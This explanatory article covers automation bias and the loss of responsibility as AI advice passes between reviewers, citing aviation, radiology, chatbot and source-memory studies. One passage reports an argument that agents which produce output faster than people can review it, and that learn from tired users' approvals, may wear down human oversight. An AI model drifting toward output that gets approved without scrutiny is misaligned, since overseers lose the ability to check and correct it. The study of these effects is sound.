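# Over-trust in AI advice and lost responsibility when decisions pass between machines and people

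## What over-trust is and how responsibility is divided

Many official decisions now start with a computer's estimate and pass through several people before someone signs them. In an invented but ordinary case, a city's engineering department runs a program that estimates, from inspection photographs, how long each bridge can go without major repair. For one bridge the screen shows 12 years, with a range of 4 to 15 and a warning that the photographs don't show the underside of the deck. An analyst types "remaining life: 12 years" into the bridge's file. A manager drafting the budget cites the file and moves the bridge down the repair list. The director signs the budget. Two winters later a piece of concrete falls from the deck onto a car.

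Nobody lied, and each person did roughly what their job required. But the analyst left out the range and the warning, and by the time the number reached the director, it looked like an engineer's finding.

A relay is a step at which one person or system passes advice to another, who uses it. The bridge estimate went through three relays: from program to analyst, from analyst to manager, and from manager to director. The director is the signer, the person whose name or approval makes the decision official. A machine-origin label is any mark, statement or record that shows the next recipient that a machine produced all or part of what they received. A note in the file reading "estimated by software from photographs" would have been one. A provenance record is a more detailed log of which system produced an output, from what data, and who changed or approved it. An office that keeps neither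 depends on source memory, which is people's memory of where a piece of information came from, as distinct from memory of its content.

Some organisations also require a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. At Amazon, more-senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times.

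The recipient in a relay can also be a machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that use older scanning programs to look for security flaws in software rely too heavily on the scanners' assurances, much as people do. When several AI agents work in sequence, one agent's output often becomes the next one's input. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that errors can then grow from one agent to the next and become hard to detect or attribute.

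### Over-trust and automation bias

Over-trust means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. For example, a program that is right about nineteen bridges in twenty deserves a good deal of reliance in general, but much less for a bridge whose underside it had no view of.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of the subject, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and defines overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. The attitude and the behaviour usually go together, but not always. In a flight-simulation experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, students guessed that a computer aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed its wrong instructions in about four cases out of six, against gauges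 that they knew to be accurate. The students underestimated the aid but still relied on it too much, and it is the reliance that harms people affected by a decision.

People can also trust automation too little. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of their benefit. The aim is therefore to match trust to capability, which is harder than being suspicious. Part of this is what Lee and See call resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes more capable automation from less capable. Relays reduce resolution. The manager in the bridge department sees "12 years" for both a well-photographed bridge and a badly photographed one, and has no reason to treat the two numbers differently.

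Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system did not flag. Following bad advice is a commission error, which the manager would make by accepting the 12 years despite having an inspector's letter about cracks in the deck. If the program overlooks a rusted bearing and so nobody checks the bearings, that is an omission error. Omission errors are probably harder to reconstruct afterwards, because the file contains no bad advice to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in settings from aviation to AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must account for their actions.

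### Four meanings of "responsible"

When the concrete hits the car, people will ask who is responsible. They may mean who caused the accident, who is to blame, who is legally liable or who has to account for it, and each question can have a different answer.

Many people helped to cause the harm. If the analyst had copied the warning, or the manager had phoned an inspector, or the director had asked where the number came from, the repair might have gone ahead. The natural test of a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. That test works tolerably well for the bridge but fails badly in systems with overlapping parts. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, rebuilt a film recommender in which nine separate search routes propose candidates, another step merges their lists, and a ranking model picks the ten films the user sees. For one user, *Mary Poppins*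 did not make the ten. Switching off one of the routes by itself changed nothing. But when three other routes were already off and the film was still missing, switching off that route too brought the film in at sixth place. The route had never proposed *Mary Poppins* but had been supporting competing films, an effect that switching it off by itself did not reveal.

Across three datasets, removing one component at a time revealed at most 7.45% of the causes that this fuller test found. A log of which route proposed which film would not have revealed the rest either. Similarly, if two departments in an office had each filed the same bad estimate, each could truthfully say that removing its estimate alone would have changed nothing.

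The audit by Li and colleagues identifies technical causes but makes no finding about intent or legal liability. Blame requires more than causation. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) bases personal responsibility on a causal criterion, what an official's conduct contributed, and a volitional one, whether the official acted knowingly and freely. An analyst whose software had room for only one number contributed as much to the bridge decision as anyone, but is perhaps not much to blame. A manager who had read the inspector's letter is more to blame.

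Legal liability varies by jurisdiction and can differ from blame. A city may owe the car's owner compensation for an employee's carelessness even if its leaders did nothing wrong, and a public body may deserve blame but be immune from criminal penalties. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, reported that most European countries gave all public bodies this immunity, and that only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for both central and local government.

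In Bovens's narrow sense, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from bad publicity to prison. Having to answer does not imply guilt, so the bridge director could give the city council a full account and be judged favourably.

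Openness alone does not amount to accountability on this definition, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. Machine-origin labels and provenance records do not amount to accountability either, but they matter because they give a forum material to work with. A council that does not know a program produced the 12-year figure will question the director about engineering judgement and never ask about the photographs.

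### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

Three ideas from philosophy and social science describe how the search for a responsible person can go wrong.

Some philosophers argue that when a machine causes harm through behaviour nobody could control or foresee, it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. They call this a responsibility gap. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn cannot in principle predict what the machines will later do, so they cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. He thought society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap. Other philosophers dispute that the gap exists.

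The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding one responsible person when many people each contributed a little to an outcome. Thompson's article is about this problem in government, and Bovens describes how it arises when decisions cross several desks and people move on before anyone can see how their ideas turned out. An organisation's actions are then often a product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

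A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but here the person absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level and the operators were inferring it from a tank reading that misled them.

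These problems are easy to confuse, but they call for different responses. Better records would help with many hands, where the problem is largely that outsiders cannot tell who did what. They would not close a true responsibility gap, which remains even when every fact is known. A crumple zone misplaces blame, and the remedy is to look further up the chain for people who had more control. Signers can easily become crumple zones because their names are on the page and the programmers' names are not. The Straits Times column argues that blaming whoever took the final decision may be unfair if the system overwhelmed them with fast-moving output or did nothing to counter automation bias. That is right, but it does not excuse every signer. A director who had a week to ask where a number came from, and did not ask, had some control and failed to use it.

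When many people contributed to a decision, a forum still has to choose whom to hold to account, and Bovens lists four ways of doing so. It can hold the whole organisation to account, which avoids having to identify individuals. It can hold the person at the top to account for everyone below. It can pick any member, on the theory that all share in what the group does, though Bovens thinks this is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers morally the most adequate. This last option is also the most demanding, because the forum must first establish what each person contributed, which is very hard when the file no longer shows where its key number came from.

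### What three reviewers catch

Organisations often treat a long chain as a safeguard, on the reasoning that more people will catch more mistakes. The following figures are an illustration, not data, and they assume that each reviewer's check is independent of the others. If a system errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewers catch shares *c₁*, *c₂* and *c₃* of the errors that reach them, the share of all cases in which an error gets through is

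*e* × (1 − *c₁*) × (1 − *c₂*) × (1 − *c₃*).

Suppose the bridge program gets 100 of every 1,000 estimates wrong. If the analyst, the manager and the director each catch half of the errors they see, 50 wrong estimates get past the analyst, 25 past the manager and 12.5 past the director. This reduces the error rate from 10% to 1.25%.

Now suppose that the analyst passes on the estimates without recording where they came from. The analyst still catches half of the bad ones. The manager and the director each assume that an engineer has already checked the figures, so they look them over lightly and each catch only a tenth of the errors that reach them. The 50 bad estimates that get past the analyst fall to 45 after the manager's review and 40.5 after the director's, or 4.05% of the total. One careful reviewer working alone would have let through 5%. The two extra reviews therefore lower the error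 rate by less than one percentage point, although the three signatures make the budget look well checked.

Even the 1.25% is probably too low, because checks are seldom independent. Errors that get past one careful person tend to be hard to spot, and the next person usually works from the same file. In the bridge example, rereading the file can't show a reviewer the underside of the deck. If all three reviewers would spot the same 50 bad estimates and miss the same other 50, the rate is 5% however carefully they read.

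Skitka's second flight-simulation experiment provides some evidence on this. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which both members were told that they were responsible for monitoring the instruments. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the computer aid failed to announce, and the pairs did not do significantly better than the students working alone. If a lone monitor misses about 31% of such events, two independent monitors should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 events in six. The second student in each pair also had a stack of multiplication problems to work through, which put the pairs at some disadvantage, but most managers and directors also have other work. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility also made more errors of both kinds. This correlation comes from a questionnaire they filled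 in afterwards, so some of them may have been rationalizing their mistakes. It does fit the assumption in the arithmetic that people check less when they believe checking is somebody else's job.

In the bridge department example, it is easy to see where things went wrong because we can see the original screen. That is rarely possible in real chains. For each one, we need to find out at which relay people stopped passing on the caveats or the fact that the advice came from a machine, and who ultimately had to answer for the decision.

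## Experiments on following machine advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and the early experiments took place in flight simulators. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 80 student volunteers on a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it did much better, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

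In her report to NASA, Skitka compared performance on the same events with and without an aid, and concluded that having the aid, rather than a general tendency to complacency, caused the omission errors. On events where the aid made no error, students who had it did modestly better than those without it, so anyone who judged the aid by an ordinary flight would have approved of it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether expertise protects people from over-trusting machine advice, using 27 radiologists rather than students in a basic simulator. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Beside each image they saw a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested grades were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

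| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap in each row combines the benefit of good advice with the damage from bad advice, so it overstates the damage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Clinics might soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. But if errors were rarer, each one could be more likely to mislead readers, because they would have less reason for suspicion.

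Expertise appeared to help more in a smaller experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. With only nine readers, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects against false AI advice.

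### Cognitive surrender

The most detailed recent evidence concerns chatbots. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments at the Wharton School with a total of 1,372 participants. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person hands over one task but keeps thinking about the problem.

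Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example of this type, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would need to make 100. The answer is five minutes, but many people think of 100. Each puzzle came with a chatbot that participants could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. It ran on GPT-4o, but the model's ability hardly matters because the instructions fixed its answers.

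In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

The 79.8% figure can make the chatbot's advice look more harmful than it was, because the faulty answer was always the tempting one. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, many of them presumably by giving that same answer. A better measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 percentage points. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it averaged roughly 51%, better than those without it. If they had used it the same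 way regardless of its accuracy, it would have needed to be right on only about 36% of the puzzles for them to do as well as people working alone.

Following the chatbot therefore worked tolerably on average but badly on some puzzles, and participants were poor at telling which ones. Their average confidence was 77.0% with access to the chatbot and 65.3% without, and it did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct, so a colleague's confidence is of some use as a signal. But an analyst who had used this chatbot would pass on its mistakes about as confidently as its correct answers.

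"Surrender" may not be the right word for what happened. The experiment recorded whether people consulted the chatbot and what they answered, but not whether they thought about the problem. Someone who copied the chatbot's answer would look the same in the data as someone who worked through its rationale and found it convincing. Participants also had no particular reason to expect the chatbot to be wrong half the time. People who reported more trust in AI followed faulty advice more often, and people who scored higher on a short test of reasoning ability followed it less often, but both results would be expected whether people copied the answers or were convinced by the rationale.

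### Why people stop checking

One reason people follow machine advice without checking it is that it has been reliable in the past. In an invented example, checking an estimate takes an analyst one hour, and an undetected error wastes 100 hours of the city's time. If a check always finds the error, checking saves time overall as long as more than 1% of estimates are wrong. Once the program's error rate falls to 0.5%, the analyst saves time by never checking, and then every error gets through. The analyst's choice is reasonable, but the calculation goes badly wrong if errors cluster in a certain type of case, such as badly photographed bridges.

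The form of the help also seems to matter. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), an essay summarizing his research, he reports that people who received direct answers relied on the system more over time. When it later gave incorrect guidance, this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. The essay gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It does suggest that a trial period that goes well is a poor test of human review, since reviewers may be learning during the trial to stop checking.

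Another reason is the volume of output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews earlier research on people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps of a task with little direct human involvement. An agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than a person can review them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

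Shaw and Nave's second experiment shows the effect of time pressure by itself. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. Without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9% with no limit and 32.6% with one. But the time limit did not make people more deferential. They followed faulty advice on 72.3% of the puzzles where they consulted the chatbot, compared with 74.6% for people with unlimited time. Deference was already so high that time pressure could add little to it. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit still lowered accuracy on puzzles with faulty advice, from 20.4% to 12.1%.

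Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation" described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983: the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. They add that training systems on users' approvals may worsen the problem, because tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, and the system then learns to produce more of it. They present this loop as a possibility and report no new experiment. Their evidence that users approve actions with little scrutiny is stronger than their evidence that users lose skills lastingly, which comes partly from self-reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for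 the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as they happen.

### When overriding the machine costs more than following it

In the explanations so far, people fail to notice that the advice is wrong. They may also notice and follow it anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a recommendation changes how bad a mistake is for the person who makes it.

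Their main example is a judge who must release or jail a defendant before trial. Let *a* be the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *b* the cost of releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear. A judge who wants to keep expected costs down should release the defendant when the probability of trouble is no higher than

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Now suppose that an algorithm recommends jail. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and something goes wrong, the judge bears an extra personal cost *d*, such as an audit, a hostile headline or simply more regret. The judge now releases only when the probability is no higher than

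*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*).

With invented values of *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *d* = 5, the limit falls from 20% to 10%. A judge who puts the risk at 15% after considering everything, including the algorithm's recommendation, then orders jail despite believing that release is right.

The effect reverses when the machine recommends the riskier option. In the bridge department, the program's figure of 12 years is in effect a recommendation to wait. Let *a* be the loss from an unnecessary repair and *b* the loss from a missed one, again 1 and 4, and let *d* = 3 be the manager's extra embarrassment if a repair ordered against the program's advice proves unnecessary. The manager will now wait unless the chance of serious damage exceeds (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *d*), or 50%, compared with 20% without the embarrassment. A manager who has read the inspector's letter and puts the chance at 40% will still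 wait.

This manager already thinks the program is probably too optimistic for this bridge, so better information about its accuracy would not help. It would help to give the manager less to lose by disagreeing, or to avoid putting them in that position. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a designer should issue a recommendation less often when people have more to lose by overriding it, and can gain by letting the algorithm return "don't know" when it is unsure. They also consider withholding risk scores in borderline cases, which discards real information but leaves the person free to act on what they know.

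The model is theoretical, but an experiment with trainee radiologists produced the pattern it predicts. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast imaging with an AI whose risk estimates were sometimes wrong. When the estimate was wrong but the trainees graded the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. The opposite, a wrong grade with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The trainees may have been protecting themselves, or they may have believed that the AI had information the image didn't show, but their choices alone don't show which.

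### When people reject the machine

A large body of research also covers the opposite problem. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than the alternative. This is called algorithm aversion, a term from 2015 work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. Practitioners take both problems seriously. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes both automation bias and algorithmic aversion.

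The two findings are compatible, largely because aversion follows mistakes that people see. In the mammography study and in Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, nobody told participants which suggestions had been wrong until it was too late to matter. Many offices work in a similar way. The budget director in the bridge department sees a column of plausible numbers and may not learn for years, or ever, that one of them was bad. Over-trust therefore seems the more likely problem at the later relays. Aversion is more likely among people who work with the program every day and see its mistakes, though an analyst who had stopped believing the program could still pass on its numbers because the form required them.

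Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, which found that explaining a system's answers does not automatically reduce over-reliance. Explanations help mainly when following them takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided, and when users have a real incentive to scrutinize the output. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot's faulty answers came with rationales, and most people who consulted it accepted those answers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an explanation can be wrong, or can anchor the user to the system's answer.

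### Which countermeasures worked

Shaw and Nave's third experiment had the most encouraging result. They paid 238 of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so seeing errors made them more selective without turning them against the chatbot.

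Even so, they got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% for people in the same group on a puzzle without the chatbot. Their average accuracy across good and bad advice was 63.3%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time brought no visible benefit to people who were trying hard. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear which produced the result. If it was mainly the feedback, offices will find the result hard to reproduce, because a reviewer rarely learns within seconds whether a decision was right.

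In a flight-simulation study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that a trained person knows what to check when the system gives an instruction, but has no prompt to check anything when it gives none.

Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed effects on automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, summarizes earlier flight-simulation research in which responsibility for overall performance or decision accuracy reduced the bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. This correlation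 was found afterwards, and may only show that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to falsely remember seeing cues they had expected. A reviewer's written justification is therefore not proof that the reviewer checked anything, even when an office requires one.

Another approach is to slow people down at the moment of decision. The computer scientist Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions, on 200 online workers. *Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that such an obstacle might be a checklist or a timer that prevents a quick answer. When the simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, people did better with these obstacles than with explanations, but they disliked the obstacles. That is a serious drawback because managers are likely to switch off a safeguard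 that annoys their staff and slows the work.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a much longer list of measures. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the system's, which would also give auditors a record. Employers could rotate reviewers between tasks, or plant known errors in the output and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Planted errors would at least measure whether review works, which most sign-off procedures never do. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this would also be a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the data to judge performance. The list draws on earlier research, but nobody has yet shown that the measures together keep reviewers alert for months.

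### One person and one machine

Nearly all of these experiments test one person using one system. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes the wider research on oversight for relying heavily on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The experiments closest to testing a chain of decisions used pairs, and adding a second person to monitor the system did not significantly reduce missed events. Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow the automation's wrong instructions. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), subjects received a second opinion along with an AI's advice, and in some cases they believed it came from another online worker. The effect of the second opinion did not differ significantly by source.

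In both designs, everybody could see the machine's advice directly, but the manager in the bridge department receives only the analyst's version of it. Recording an independent judgement first may work well for the analyst, but it is of little use to a manager who has never seen the photographs. The manager may also give the number more weight than the analyst did. In experiments, Spatola found that human expertise influenced people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise did. If that holds in offices, a program's estimate becomes more persuasive once it looks like a colleague's finding.

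## Whether people remember and disclose that a machine was the source

People can mistake a program's estimate for a colleague's own finding when the colleague has forgotten where it came from or prefers not to say. An office that doesn't label or log machine output can only find out by asking, so it relies on colleagues to remember the source and disclose it.

### Who had the idea, a week later

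The most direct test of whether people remember that a machine was the source is *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026). Its 184 participants were adults in the United States and Britain, about three quarters of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and gave five ideas per problem, each a few keywords long. They came up with the ideas alone for half of the problems and had to paste them from a chatbot's answers for the rest. They then explained each idea in a sentence, again using the chatbot half the time.

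About six days later, the researchers showed participants their own 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, participants said whether the idea had come from them or from working with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording. Nobody had told them there would be a memory test, and fewer than one in ten guessed that one was coming.

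| Source of the idea | Source of the wording | Correct about the idea | Correct about the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The 37.7% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants remembered working on nearly all of these sentences, but they usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. They also made the opposite mistake, recognising their own idea only 64% of the time when the chatbot had worded it.

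People probably work out who had an idea partly from who wrote the sentence. Someone who remembers writing it assumes the idea was also theirs. That shortcut gives the right answer only when the idea and the wording have the same source, which fits the results in the table. Zindulka and colleagues similarly suggest that developing an idea may make it feel self-generated. They advise people who rely on memory to do a task either entirely alone or entirely with AI. If the shortcut explains the results, this advice is weaker than it looks, because people who use AI throughout may be getting the right answer without remembering any better.

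Office work often combines what a person and a machine produce. The analyst in the bridge department took a number from a program and typed the file entry personally. It may be easier to remember that a number came from a specialised program than that a suggestion about ocean plastic came from a chatbot, but the analyst handles hundreds of these numbers, which could make the source of any one harder to recall.

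### Separating memory from guessing

Some of the correct answers in the table were lucky guesses. To estimate how many, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps and gives each step a probability. A person first recognises a sentence as one they worked on, with probability *d*. Having recognised it, they remember its source with probability *s*. If they don't remember, they guess, and they guess "AI" with probability *β*. The chance of correctly naming AI as the source of something they recognise is therefore

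*s* + (1 − *s*) × *β*,

and the chance of correctly naming themselves is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *β*).

For ideas, people remembered the source only about two times in five (*s* = 0.39). Otherwise they guessed, leaning slightly towards themselves (the probability of guessing the AI was *β* = 0.43). Together, these estimates imply that people correctly attributed 65% of the AI's ideas and 74% of their own. Memory for the source of the wording was better (*s* = 0.62), perhaps because the test displayed the sentences but not the original keywords. When people had to guess about wording, they leaned towards the AI (*β* = 0.60), possibly because smooth sentences read like a chatbot's. Recognition was the same for both, at 0.86.

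These are averages over all four combinations, and they can't reproduce the worst result, 37.7%. Under the model, a person who remembered nothing and always guessed would still identify 43% of the AI's ideas. Something was misleading people about the ideas they had worded, and the model doesn't account for that.

### Confident and wrong

At the end, participants estimated their own scores. The average overstatement was fairly modest, at 12% for ideas and 6% for wording. A person who got 50 answers right for ideas would typically have claimed about 56.

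More worryingly, when participants had worded an AI idea themselves, they were almost equally confident about its source whether they were right or wrong, averaging 80 out of 100. For ideas they had produced and worded alone, they were about 11 points more confident when right. A manager who asks an analyst "are you sure this was your own estimate?" would therefore learn almost nothing from the answer if the analyst had reworded a machine's output, though the answer would be of some use if the analyst had worked alone.

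The experiment may exaggerate the problem in some respects. Participants produced 40 short items in one sitting, had no reason to keep track of them and could not consult their chat histories. Someone who wrote one important report with a chatbot would probably remember doing so. But the experiment may also understate how much people forget over longer periods, since a week is much shorter than the two winters between the bridge estimate and the accident.

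### Readers who never used the machine

People later in a decision chain read the AI's advice without having worked with the AI themselves. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readers sort what they read by whether an AI or a human wrote it, without being prompted to.

The researchers told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and gave them short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content, such as a chatbot, and three with human-written content, such as an online encyclopedia. Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a mock screenshot of one of the sites. In a surprise test, they saw the same statements along with 42 new ones and had to say whether each was new and, if not, which site it came from.

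This method, called "Who Said What?", comes from social psychology, where researchers have used people's mistakes to test whether they mentally sort speakers by gender or age. Suppose a statement came from ChatGPT and the reader picks a wrong site. Two of the five wrong sites are AI sites, so a reader guessing at random would pick one of them 40% of the time. A reader who forgot the site but remembered that the source was a machine would choose only among the AI sites. If wrong answers fall within the right category more often than guessing would produce, readers must have remembered the category. Metzger and colleagues also used a processing tree to separate category memory from guessing.

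Readers recognised the statements well. But when they had forgotten which AI site a statement came from, the estimated probability that they still remembered it was an AI site was 0.00 (standard error 0.06), compared with 0.12 for human-written sites.

Metzger and colleagues point out that participants hardly remembered the individual websites either, so they may have ignored sources altogether, since trivia gave them little reason to pay attention. The result suggests that an office can't count on readers to notice and remember on their own that a machine was the source, though it doesn't show that people are especially bad at remembering machine sources. The researchers plan to test whether making the source more prominent helps.

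### The sleeper effect

A reader may also take a reason for doubt seriously at first and then gradually stop applying it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time as its link to a doubtful source or a warning weakens. Carl Hovland and colleagues reported it in 1949 from a study of an army propaganda film shown to American soldiers. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

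Hovland's group first assumed that people forget the source of a message. Later experiments found that people could often still name the source when asked, so the group proposed that, over time, the message comes to mind without its source. In the same way, an office analyst could correctly say that a figure came from a program if asked, but still use it every day without thinking of the program's limits.

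Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called the sleeper effect "notoriously difficult" to obtain, and found in their own experiments that it appeared mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets. People who had received a reason for doubt moved very slightly towards the message over time, by 0.08 standard deviations. People who had received no message moved by the same amount, so on average there was no sleeper effect in the strict sense. People who had heard the message from a credible source became less persuaded, by 0.21 standard deviations, so on average the source mattered less as time passed.

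Persuasion actually rose, by about 0.25, when the reason for doubt came after the message and recipients were able and motivated to think about the content. It did not rise when the reason for doubt came first. The increase was larger when the reason for doubt had initially cancelled most of the message's influence. In the few data sets that measured whether people remembered the reason for doubt, the increase was also larger where fewer did.

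A manager who studies an estimate carefully and then reads a caveat at the bottom of the page nearly meets these conditions. Putting the caveat above the number would be an easy precaution. The evidence is indirect, though, because most participants were students reading about issues that hardly affected them. The sleeper effect also requires some initial doubt, which a manager who trusts the program more than the analyst doesn't have.

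Labels on advertising are a closer parallel to labels that disclose a machine source. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people found product claims less credible when a label identified them as advertising, but the source affected their ratings much less at a later test. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same idea to warnings on false news and notes that a friend might later send the reader the article without its warning. That would be a relay in the sense used here, and nothing in the second copy would remind the reader of their earlier doubt.

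### Remembering and keeping quiet

Many people know that they used AI but hide it. In *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. That figure doesn't measure how many people hide AI use that their employer allows. In *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you*, Cawley (2026) covered a report claiming that some workers hide their AI skills from colleagues to protect their advantage.

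People probably also underreport their own AI use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. Embarrassment is the more obvious explanation, though some of the gap could come from people overestimating how much their colleagues use AI.

*The Fabricated Front* (2026), which draws on workers' own accounts, describes people who hide AI use from managers and evaluators but discuss it openly with peers, who can often spot it anyway. Workers who want to protect an edge, like those in the report that Cawley covered, would have more reason to hide their methods from peers, so whom workers hide AI use from may depend on whether they fear a manager's judgement or a colleague's competition. One early-years educator removed the many dashes from AI-written observations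 because they were a giveaway. Another worker had AI do all the work on a database design, and colleagues now come to that worker for expertise on the subject. In that case AI's role is no longer visible, and the person answering follow-up questions may not understand the original output.

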